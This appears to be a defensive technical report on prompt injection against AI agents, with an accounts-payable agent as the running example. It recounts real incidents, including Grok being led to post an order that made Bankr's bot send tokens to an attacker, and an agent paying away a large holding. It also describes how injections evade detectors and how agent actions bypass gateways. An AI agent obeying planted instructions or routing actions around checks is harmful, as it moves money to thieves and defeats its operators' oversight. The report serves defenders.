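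Sewani concludes that attackers are already using indirect injection as a weapon. He presents the texts they wrote but reports no agent that acted on them and no victim. Some of the texts may be jokes. One asks for a poem, and another has a developer's label calling it funny, though Sewani suspects the label is a disguise. The search also relied on a few well-known phrases, so it would have missed anything worded differently.

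A day later, Google published a larger study and drew a milder conclusion. Its researchers searched for known phrases in Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. They used Google's Gemini model to classify the matches, then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were simple, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

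Google found that detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute number, however, so the rise may have started from a very low base. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. More importantly for an accounts department, it contains no private emails, so it can't show how many malicious invoices companies receive.

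Khodayari and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page for every 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. Sewani saw shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, but they are weak evidence of organisation because anyone can copy text from a web page.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models to measure how often the injections worked. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 per cent of cases when they received a page as plain text. The rate was lower when the software preserved the page's structure. These rates are low for injections not tailored to a particular agent, but an attacker can try many times with little effort.

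At least one attempt took more effort and had a clear commercial motive. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a web page that advertised glasses at a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in use.

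### Confirmed losses

The clearest loss occurred in May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by giving a bot plain-language orders on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker got Grok to decode a message in Morse code and publish the result in a reply addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

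*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) values the tokens at about 150,000 dollars, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* gives about 200,000. A Bankr developer said that 80 per cent of the money had already come back, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. The same report explains that Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but had not carried the block over to the latest version of its bot. The company restored the block after the theft. Grok was a confused deputy, because its account had authority over the wallet and a stranger supplied the words it posted.

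On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and it promised to reimburse the owners. The loss is confirmed, but it is not certain that prompt injection caused it. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), the founder of a security firm attributes the theft to the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot and mentions prompt injection. One victim suspected instead that the attacker had obtained his wallet's private keys.

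An agent can also lose money when a stranger asks for some. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that was asked for cryptocurrency worth about 320 dollars. It sent its entire holding of one token, which its operator valued at about 450,000 dollars. The incident was recorded as an error by the agent. A limit on the size of each payment could have stopped the transfer without anyone having to work out why the agent made it.

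All three cases involved cryptocurrency, whose transfers outsiders can trace on a public ledger. Outsiders cannot see when a company pays a false invoice, and the company may prefer to keep the loss quiet. The lack of similar reports from accounts departments is therefore weak evidence that their agents have not made such payments.

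## Where a filter can be placed and what it does with a flagged input

An invoice passes through several pieces of software before the company pays it, and a filter can be placed at any of them. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports four points: the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A post by agentgateway (2026), an open-source project for controlling agent traffic, describes a toolkit with eight points, which also include the start and end of a session. The text available at each point matters more than the number of points, because a filter can check only what it receives.

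### Following one invoice

**The user's message.** The clerk asks the agent to pay Baker Ltd's latest invoice. A filter here receives the clerk's request and anything pasted into it, but not the invoice. If an incoming email starts the agent, there is no user message to check.

**Retrieved documents.** The agent may look up Baker Ltd's contract in a document store. Many stores convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find passages with similar meaning. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns that text is hard to inspect in this form and recommends filtering it before conversion. The guidance mainly covers confidential data, but filtering before conversion also makes sense for planted instructions. This check runs once per document, so the company should run it again on the originals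 when it gets a better filter. The company can also check passages as the agent retrieves them, as the chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) does.

**Tool output.** The email, the invoice text and the supplier record all reach the agent as tool output. A filter here receives the attacker's words before the agent does, so this is the most useful place for an injection detector. But a detector that receives only the tool output has no access to the clerk's request and can't check whether the account number belongs to Baker Ltd.

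**Memory.** A saved note that Baker Ltd has changed banks is one harmless-looking sentence in the agent's own words. A filter that receives only the note can't determine which email prompted it, so the software would have to give the filter the source too. Foundry's four points don't include memory, although a check on tool calls would cover it if the agent saves notes through a tool. An open specification from Microsoft includes an agent's stored state among its five checkpoints.

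**The proposed tool call.** The agent is about to call the payment tool. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a company can have an outside service check each call before it runs. The service receives the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the chosen tool with its proposed values, and the agent's reason for choosing it. It could therefore detect that the account in the payment order differs from the one in the supplier record. Microsoft (2026) argues for checks at this point because a manipulated agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The agent's stated reason deserves little trust, since hidden text may have influenced it too. Comparing the accounts also won't reveal a problem if the supplier record is false, because the two will match.

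A filter on the **final reply** can stop an email that contains the supplier list, but it can't recall a payment the agent has already made. It also works poorly with chat products that display a reply word by word. FINOS points out that checking the whole reply first removes the benefit of streaming, while checking it in parts may expose confidential text before the filter detects it. The accounts-payable agent avoids this problem because the software can hold a supplier email until the check is complete.

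### Actions that bypass the checks

A check covers only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which of them each of eight designs would check. The designs ranged from no control to a control inside the operating system.

A harness is the program that passes a model's tool calls to the tools. A basic gateway inspects network traffic between the harness and the tools. Of the 15 paths, it reliably covers only one, tool calls sent over HTTP. If the payment tool runs on the same machine as the agent, its calls may never cross the gateway. Routing local tools through the gateway raises the number of covered paths to three, and checks inside the harness cover five.

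The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, programs and network connections. In principle, a check there could cover 13 paths. But it would receive only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, without the name of the tool the agent called or the text of the invoice.

Five paths bypass every design outside the kernel. One is a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends, and another is a job the agent hands to a scheduler to run later. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives more information about each call but covers none of the five paths.

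Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 paths and derived the rest by analysis. Their test used 15 scripted actions and no language model. They counted an action as checked if it reached a control, whether or not the control made the right decision. When they combined a gateway with the harness's checks, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. The kernel-level control they tested checked seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call, far less than a control in that position could check.

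An accounts-payable agent with three tools and no ability to run code has few of these other paths, while an agent with a command shell has many. A company that relies on a gateway to supervise an agent with a shell may therefore be checking only a small part of what the agent does.

### Preparing text for the filter

Most safety models take plain text, so software must first extract the words from a PDF. A scanned invoice is an image, so it needs character recognition. The extracted text may include invisible characters or words that appear in white on a white background. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta that they adjusted to resist attacks disguised with extra spaces or broken-up words.

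Deleting all invisible text from an invoice would also remove the layer of recognised text that scanning software often puts behind the page image to make the document searchable. A safer rule is to compare the invisible text with the visible page and hold the invoice if they differ.

Long documents also need splitting. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured their detector's speed on 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. At that size, a 10,000-word contract makes about 26 pieces. The software scores each piece and can flag the whole contract if any one looks malicious. The pieces should overlap, because an instruction that crosses a boundary might otherwise look harmless in both halves.

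Text can get through unexamined whenever the filter and the agent receive different versions of a document.

| What the filter receives | What the agent receives | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| The first part of a long file | The whole file | The rest of the file |
| The text stored in a PDF | Pictures of its pages | Words that appear only in the pictures |
| A cleaned copy | The original | Whatever the cleaning removed |
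| An email | The email and its attachments | The attachments |

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports the speed of a filter in commercial use, with each check limited to 4,096 tokens. That is enough for a one-page invoice but not for a 10,000-word contract. A company that uses a filter with such a limit has to know whether the software splits, rejects or silently truncates longer text.

Some gaps come from the filter's design. Microsoft's content filter can detect indirect attacks only if developers mark where each document begins and ends in the model's input, so it can't detect one in an invoice pasted in without those markers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style and deliberately gives no result on short inputs, which contain too little text to compare. A payment reference is often only a few words long, so it may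 get no result. The company should treat a missing result as "not examined", because a program that treats it as "safe" will pass the text on.

The simplest way to close most of these gaps is to extract the text once and give the agent exactly the text that the filter checked. If the software can't open an attachment or read a scan, it can hold that file for a clerk.

### Responses to a flagged input

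Holding an email for a clerk is one of several ways to respond to a flag. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a toolkit used to build agents, lists five: allow, block, redact, retry, or hold a tool call for approval.

The simplest response to a flagged input is to block it. When Microsoft's content filter flags a prompt, it returns an error and the main model produces no answer. Microsoft also offers approved customers a mode that reports the filter's findings but blocks nothing. A company could use this mode to learn how often the filter would flag real invoices before letting the filter interrupt payments.

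Stopping the whole task makes sense when the agent may already have acted on malicious text. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a travel-planning agent opens a web page with hidden instructions. If Prompt Guard 2 flags the page, the software drops it and the agent can continue without having read it. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the page, a second model examines the agent's reasoning and stops the run when the agent turns from planning a trip to collecting the user's private messages. Dropping the page at that point would not be enough, because the instructions have already affected the agent's plan.

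A narrower response is to remove only the suspect text. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes a product that can replace sensitive data with a placeholder. That works well for a card number, which has clear boundaries, but an injection may not have clear boundaries because the attacker can work it into an ordinary sentence. *MINE* (2026) instead keeps only the passages relevant to the user's question. If a clerk asks about payment terms, this removes an unrelated instruction hidden in the contract. But if the clerk asks where to send the money, a passage with false bank details is relevant, so it stays in.

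*AgentSentry* (2026) tests whether outside text is driving the agent's next action by replaying the step under controlled conditions. It then cleans the context so the task can continue, which saves work that blocking would lose. The replays increased the average time on harmless tasks from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds.

The last option is to ask a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a checker that allows a tool call, refuses it or asks the user a question. The checker gives a reason for its decision, so a clerk might learn that the account in a payment order doesn't match the supplier record. Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety model used for comparison, returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so the clerk would have to find the problem.

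### Replacing a whole tool output

A common way to use Prompt Guard 2 is to run it on every tool output and replace any flagged output with a notice. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement. The detector scores each output for safety. If the score is at least 0.5, the agent receives the output unchanged. Otherwise, it receives only the notice "Data omitted because a prompt injection was detected".

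The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool outputs contain injections. They ran it with two open models, Google's Gemma (12 billion parameters) and Nvidia's Nemotron (30 billion).

| Result on AgentDojo | Gemma, no filter | Gemma, filter | Nemotron, no filter | Nemotron, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 39.5% | 16.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
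| User's task completed during an attack | 64.0% | 42.9% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| User's task completed with no attack | 84.5% | 84.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |

The filter more than halved the success rate of attacks on Gemma, but the agent finished far fewer of its users' tasks during attacks. This is probably because the notice replaced everything in a flagged output, including information the agent needed. False alarms don't explain the loss, because Gemma did just as well with the filter as without it when there was no attack. Dhouib and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which trains the agent to resist injections, and they ran the filter only once per test. But the pattern was the same on both models and on a second set of tasks.

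The accounts-payable agent loses little when a malicious invoice is blocked, but a single tool output may also contain legitimate items. If the agent's email tool returns 20 messages together and one contains an injection, the notice replaces all 20, and an outsider could use this to delay other suppliers' payments. Checking each email separately would remove only the malicious one. The same applies to a database lookup that returns many supplier records.

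The agent also needs instructions for what to do when it receives a notice. If it can't read Baker Ltd's record, it might rely on the account printed on the invoice, which is the worst choice. A fixed rule in the payment software could refuse any payment for which the lookup failed.

### When the filter is down

When a filter crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long, a system that fails open lets text or actions through, while one that fails closed stops them.

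Microsoft's content filter fails open, meaning that the main model still answers if the filter is down or too slow. The response then includes an error message showing that no filtering took place. The developers' software has to check for that message to detect the failure.

The outside check on tool calls in Copilot Studio also fails open by default. If no decision arrives within one second, the agent runs the tool, though an administrator can choose to block the request instead. The feature was still in preview when Microsoft described it, and it does not cover the product's older "classic" agents.

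With a time limit of this kind, an input goes through unchecked if the check takes too long. *SAFETY SENTRY* reports that its checker took an average of 1.57 seconds per step in testing, so it would often have missed a one-second limit. Faster hardware might solve this, but a company should test the checker on its longest documents as well as typical ones.

Failing open is reasonable where a delay would do more harm than an occasional attack, as in a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours. The accounts-payable agent should fail closed at the payment tool, because most invoices can wait an hour but a transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover. The software should keep invoices in a queue until the filter works again. FINOS recommends logging what the filter does, and the log would also let the company recheck anything that went through during a failure.

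### Delay and running cost

Checks add to the time a user waits because they run in sequence. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calculates the total wait by adding the times for the input filter, the main model and the reply filter, plus two network delays when the filters run as outside services. An agent repeats some of these checks at every step. *StepGuard* (2026) reports an average of 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, at about 0.6 seconds each. Together they took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24 per cent of the task's total time.

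Small detectors are much faster than larger models. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes one that checks tool outputs on an ordinary processor, without the graphics processors (GPUs) that larger models need.

| Check | What one measurement covers | Hardware | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 512 tokens | A100 GPU | 19 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 512 tokens | A100 GPU | 92 |
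| *Persona Guardrail* | One call to the filter | One accelerator | 19 to 25 (median) |
| Detector in *AgentRedBench* | One tool output | Ordinary processor | 39 (median) |
| *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* | User input, retrieved passages and reply | A100 GPU | 61 (median) |
| Llama Guard 3 | One agent step | A40 GPU | 150 |
| Checker in *SAFETY SENTRY* | One agent step | A40 GPU | 1,570 |

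These figures come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they give only a rough ranking. The fast models return little more than a score or a verdict, while the slowest generates a written explanation. *Persona Guardrail*'s figure also excludes network time, which could take longer than the check itself if the filter runs in another company's data centre.

A delay of a second or two hardly matters for the accounts-payable agent, because nobody is waiting while it processes an invoice. The cost of computing may matter more, since the company pays to check every harmless invoice too. That cost can be very low. The detector in *AgentRedBench* handles about 50 tool outputs per second in batches on one processor core, so 10,000 outputs would take a little over three minutes. *AgentSentry*, by contrast, raised the average number of tokens for a harmless task from 4,654 to 11,698.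 Model providers usually charge by the token, so a company using it could pay roughly two and a half times as much for ordinary work.

### Support tickets without an agent

A filter can also protect a workflow in which no agent chooses actions. Suppose customers write to a company through a web form, a language model gives each ticket a category, a priority and a short summary, and a conventional program stores the result in a case system. A malicious ticket could make the model assign the wrong priority or write a false summary. Once stored, the ticket's text could also reach any assistant that staff later use to search old cases.

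Flowable, a maker of business process software, describes input checks that block abusive text and attempts to manipulate a model, and others that remove personal details before the model receives them. But blocking is often the wrong response for tickets. A customer who reports a phishing email may quote it in full, and an injection detector could flag the quotation. A content classifier may flag a message from someone who mentions self-harm, and that message should reach a person sooner than other tickets.

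The filter can instead control whether the model processes the ticket. The software stores every ticket in the case system but sends flagged ones to staff without an automatic summary. Developers who use Microsoft's content filter have to plan for this, because a flagged prompt returns an error and a carelessly written program might then drop the ticket. If the filter is down, tickets can go to staff in the same way, so failing closed means staff spend some time sorting tickets, but no complaints are lost. The case system should keep the flag with the ticket so that software searching old cases can leave the ticket's text out of another model's input.

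## How a safety model decides whether an input is unsafe

A filter's ability to catch unsafe inputs depends on what its safety model is designed to detect and how much information that model has about the agent's task. For example, a supplier's email might ask an accounts-payable agent to change the payee's account. A safety model designed to detect harmful subject matter would let the email through because it contains nothing violent or obscene. If the agent then makes the change, the company may pay a thief.

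### Harmful subjects and misplaced orders

A content classifier compares a text with a policy, usually a list of prohibited subjects such as violence, weapons and sexual abuse. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer writes. An injection detector looks for text that tries to redirect another model, whatever the text's subject. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, an open-source model from university researchers. The categories overlap, since Chennabasappa and colleagues list Granite Guardian among the tools that can flag signs of injection as well as policy breaches.

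| Text | Harmful subject? | Order to the agent? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's threat of violence over a late payment | Yes | No | Show it to a person |
| A line in an invoice telling the agent to change the payee's account | No | Yes | Keep it from the agent |
| The same line, typed by the clerk | No | Yes | Obey, if the clerk has the authority |
| A thief's account number on a false invoice | No | No | Compare it with the supplier's record |

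A content classifier should flag only the threat. An injection detector should flag the line in the invoice, but it might also flag the clerk's request because both use the same words. The false account number contains nothing that either tool detects.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) compared Llama Guard 3 with several injection detectors. Llama Guard 3 rarely misjudged harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore", but it missed too many injections to be reliable. Some injections, however, evidently look harmful enough to break a content policy. When *SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to protect an agent, the success rate of attacks fell from 30.8 to 7.3 per cent, but the agent completed only 30.6 per cent of its users' tasks during attacks, down from 73.8 per cent.

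### A small classifier that returns a score

The cheapest design turns a text into a single number:

1. The software splits the text into tokens.
2. A neural network processes all the tokens together and produces a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. A final layer combines that list into one number, called a logit. The higher it is, the more the text resembles the attacks in the training data.
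4. A formula converts the logit, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

`score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

A logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The filter flags the text if the score is above its threshold.

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both build on DeBERTa, a family of small language models that analyse text but do not write it. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two versions, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 22 million. The larger version suits text in several languages, while the smaller one works best in English.

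A safety model that scores a long document in pieces needs a rule for combining the scores. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseSafe-Guard, an 800-million-parameter detector for web pages. It scores overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and uses the highest logit as the score of the whole page. Under this rule, a contract whose three pieces have logits of −3.1, −2.7 and 1.4 gets a score of 1.4. The average would be about −1.5, and an attacker could lower it further by adding harmless text. Using the highest logit avoids this problem, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

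A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard works on screenshots. It scores a small image of the whole page and a series of larger overlapping strips, and again keeps the highest logit. Such a detector could examine the words in a scanned invoice without separate character recognition.

A small classifier takes only the text as input, so it is easy to install but can't check whether a request fits the user's task. The first version of Prompt Guard was designed to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. They therefore limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreaks, which are texts that use recognisable tricks to make a model ignore its rules. Examples include orders to disregard earlier instructions, demands that the model play an unsafe role,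 and formatting that imitates the markers inside a model's input.

A polite line asking the accounts-payable agent to send a payment to a new account uses none of these tricks, so Prompt Guard 2 may let it through even when the model works as its developers intended.

### Training with harmless texts that resemble attacks

Developers train a classifier on texts labelled as harmless or malicious. The training software compares the classifier's score for each text with the label, then adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the error.

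Li and Liu trained PIGuard, then called InjecGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, most of them from 20 public collections. These collections contained few attacks in some common formats, such as CSV files, which store tables as plain text, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write 435 more examples in 17 formats, including emails, tables and web pages.

A classifier trained this way can learn a shortcut. If the word "ignore" appears mostly in the malicious examples, the model may flag the word instead of the attempt to redirect another model. Li and Liu gave a detector from ProtectAI a harmless question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning. The detector put most of its weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. An invoice that tells the customer to ignore a previous reminder could trigger the same false alarm.

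The NotInject test set measures how often detectors wrongly flag harmless texts that contain words typical of malicious ones. To build it, researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in malicious texts than in harmless ones. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, each with one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The four open-source detectors in the comparison let through fewer than 60 per cent of these texts, while random guessing would have let through about half.

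Li and Liu gave a partly trained version of PIGuard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so each one the model flagged revealed a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. They didn't add NotInject itself, because training on it would have made PIGuard's score on that test meaningless. The procedure doesn't require a person to list suspicious words, but it finds only shortcuts that involve single tokens, so it would miss a bias against a whole phrase, such as a standard request to pay within 14 days.

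Prompt Guard 2's developers trained the model on a wider range of harmless and malicious examples, added attacks found while testing earlier versions, and changed the training formula to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

### Matched pages and a paired loss

Shortcuts don't have to involve words. If most of the malicious examples come from online forums and most of the harmless ones from news sites, a classifier could score well by learning to recognise forums.

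Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, dealt with this by building pairs of pages with the same layout, subject and harmless instructions. Only one page in each pair contains an injection. BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs, 32,187 of which use injections from live websites.

The researchers started with pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models each judged every page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six judgments were that it contained an injection. Another model replaced personal details and brand names around the injection but left the injection's wording unchanged. The researchers then made a copy of each page with the injection removed.

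The candidates came from pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. The collection therefore probably lacks injections that neither method could detect, and a detector trained on it may miss them too.

To train the text version of BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers used the part of each page around the injection and the same part of its clean copy. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model makes serious errors. For an attacked page *x⁺* and its clean copy *x⁻*, the loss is:

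`L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))`

The terms have these meanings:

- **f(x)** is the detector's logit for page *x*.
- **BCE**, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a logit that disagrees with the label. The label is 1 for the attacked page and 0 for the clean one. The penalty is `ln(1 + e^(−f))` for label 1 and `ln(1 + e^f)` for label 0.
- **m** is the margin by which the attacked page's logit should exceed the clean page's. It is 0.5 for the text detector.
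- **softplus(u)**, which equals `ln(1 + e^u)`, penalises a pair whose logits are too close or in the wrong order. The penalty shrinks smoothly as the gap grows.
- **λ** sets the weight of that penalty. It is 0.75 for the text detector.

Suppose the detector gives an attacked page a logit of 2 and its clean copy a logit of 1. Both logits are above zero, so a filter with a probability threshold of 0.5 would flag both pages. The label penalties are 0.13 for the attacked page and 1.31 for the clean copy, which average 0.72. For the pair, softplus(0.5 − 2 + 1) is 0.47, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.36. Adding 0.72 and 0.36 gives a loss of 1.08.

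| Logit, attacked page | Logit, clean page | Classification part | Pair part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

If training lowers the clean page's logit to −1, the loss falls to 0.28. The last row shows why the formula needs the classification part. The detector there ranks the two pages correctly by a wide margin, but it gives the attacked page a negative logit and so misses the injection. In use, the filter receives one page with no clean copy for comparison, so the logit has to classify that page correctly by itself.

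Training on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection pushes the detector to base its decision on the injection. It doesn't teach the detector to recognise whether the user has authorised an instruction, because the detector never receives the user's request.

### A language model as judge

A generative judge is a language model that receives a text, a policy and a question, such as whether the text is meant to redirect another model. Its developers can change what it flags by rewriting the policy, without collecting new examples or training a new model.

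The judge answers by predicting the next token, and it gives each possible token a probability. If the software can read these probabilities, it can turn the answer into a score:

`score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))`

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" a probability of 0.04. The remaining 0.84 belongs to other tokens that might begin a longer answer. The score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75. Dividing by the sum makes the score depend only on the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

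Many general-purpose models return a verdict without a score. In their comparison of detectors, Chen and colleagues required most models to answer 0 or 1 and give an explanation. An explanation can help a clerk, but without a score a company can't adjust the threshold to make the filter stricter or more lenient.

A general-purpose judge may also decline to answer. When given a page's HTML code, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42.0 per cent of the attacked pages and 18.2 per cent of the clean ones. The filter's software therefore needs a rule for refusals. Blocking every refused page would stop many harmless ones, but passing them all would let attacks through.

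Large judges cost far more than small classifiers. Checking 1,000 pages cost between $18.95 and $180.61 with the large commercial models, and about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard on a rented processor. A company could use the large judge only for texts where a small classifier's score is uncertain.

A separate judge has some value even if the agent already runs on a capable model. Chen and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified the injection when asked only to classify the page. However, an injection can manipulate the judge too.

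### Giving the judge the user's task

A safety model can distinguish a clerk's request to change a payee from the same words in an invoice only if its input identifies who made each request.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, is the second check in the travel-planning example. It receives the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. A large language model then describes the action, reasons about whether it serves the request, and returns a verdict.

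In one recorded test, a user asked an agent to visit two named websites and send feedback to their owners. The agent opened the first site and then one the user had not mentioned. AlignmentCheck passed the first action in 0.9 seconds and flagged the second in 1.5 seconds. It could flag the second action without recognising the injected text because the action did not fit the user's request.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tell the judge to flag only actions clearly unrelated to the request and to pass doubtful ones. They also keep tool outputs out of its input, so an injection in those outputs can't reach the judge directly. Both choices have drawbacks for the accounts-payable agent. If the clerk asks it to pay Baker Ltd and it pays the wrong account, the payment still looks related to the request. The judge also can't compare the account numbers, because the supplier's record is a tool output.

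AlignmentCheck also needs a capable model. In tests, small Llama models (1 or 3 billion parameters) raised too many false alarms to be practical. The researchers recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, where the extra cost and delay are easier to justify.

LlamaFirewall combines AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 with CodeShield, which checks the code an agent writes for insecure patterns, such as an SQL command made by joining a user's text onto a fixed string. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and code that looks suspicious goes to a slower scan that takes about 300. In Meta's own use, the quick scan was enough in about 90 per cent of cases. CodeShield catches insecure code that the other two components can miss, such as code an agent copies from a legitimate web page that contains no injection. Developers can also add their own checks, written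 as text patterns or as prompts for a language model.

### Finding and removing the suspect passage

PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions in a tool output and remove them, so the agent can still use the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that this requires the model to do two difficult jobs, searching a long text for anything suspicious and deciding whether the user's request authorises it. They found that small models struggle to do both at once.

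Their own system, SpanGuard, divides the text before any judge examines it. It first splits the text into sentences, and splits a sentence further where the meaning changes sharply between neighbouring words. It then joins the pieces into blocks, working from the beginning. At each possible join, a language model estimates the probability of the next piece's first token, given the current block. SpanGuard calculates:

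`b = −ln P(next token | current block)`

If the token has a probability of 0.2, *b* is 1.6, which suggests the text continues naturally. If the probability is 0.001, *b* is 6.9, which suggests a break. With a limit of 5, SpanGuard would join the first piece to the block and start a new block at the second. Developers set the real limit using harmless tool outputs, so this stage needs no examples of attacks.

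A small language model then checks each block separately, using the user's request and the name of the tool and field that the block came from. It assesses whether the block contains an order to the agent and whether the user's task authorises that order from that source. SpanGuard removes the block unless the model clearly confirms that it is safe. This protects against unclear or missing answers, but a model failure can also delete genuine information.

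Removing blocks works best when an injection interrupts the surrounding text. If the attacker writes the injection as a natural continuation of the payment terms, both may end up in the same block, and removing that block would remove the terms too.

A judge can also miss an order written as office procedure. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection that got past PromptArmor by presenting the theft of company messages as a routine step after a new employee joins. The text contained none of the usual phrases about disregarding instructions. A false account number would also remain in the input, because it is not an instruction.

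### Testing whether outside text controls the action

An injection that gets past a filter stays in the agent's context and can influence every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested unprotected agents on tasks with four rounds of tool use. Attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15.4 per cent in the second, 5.9 per cent in the third and 0 per cent in the fourth.

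This is a reason to check the agent's actions as well as its inputs. Three methods check the actions by changing part of the context and measuring how the agent's next action changes.

| Method | What it changes | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | Hides the user's task | The agent still makes the same tool call |
| AttriGuard | Weakens the orders in outside text | The tool call disappears or changes |
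| CausalArmor | Removes the user's request and each tool output in turn | A tool output supports the call more than the request does |

Suppose the clerk asks only for a summary of an email, but hidden text in the email makes the agent propose a payment. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent again with the same tool outputs, but replaces the clerk's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the second run also proposes the payment, the email must be causing the proposal.

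The two runs may reach the payment at different times, because the original run also has to complete the clerk's task. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the hidden-task run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into lists of numbers and raises an alarm if a call in the original run is similar enough to a stored one. A tool call that appears only in the hidden-task run does not raise an alarm, because the injection may have failed to influence the original run.

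MELON needs an extra run of the agent at each step. Because it compares only tool calls, it can't detect an injection that only falsifies a written summary. It may also miss a changed account number when the clerk has asked for a payment, because the extra run hides the clerk's request. The agent may then have no reason to pay anyone, so there would be no matching call.

**AttriGuard.** He and colleagues keep the user's task and rewrite the outside text to weaken its influence. A language model can apply three changes:

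- It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences.
- It changes orders into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it.
- It weakens claims that an action is necessary, so that a required payment becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

The agent then chooses its next action again from the rewritten text. Its earlier actions stay the same, so that small differences between two complete runs do not accumulate and cause false alarms. AttriGuard allows the original tool call if the second attempt produces the same call with the same values. If only the values differ, another language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the second attempt doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and reminds the agent of its task.

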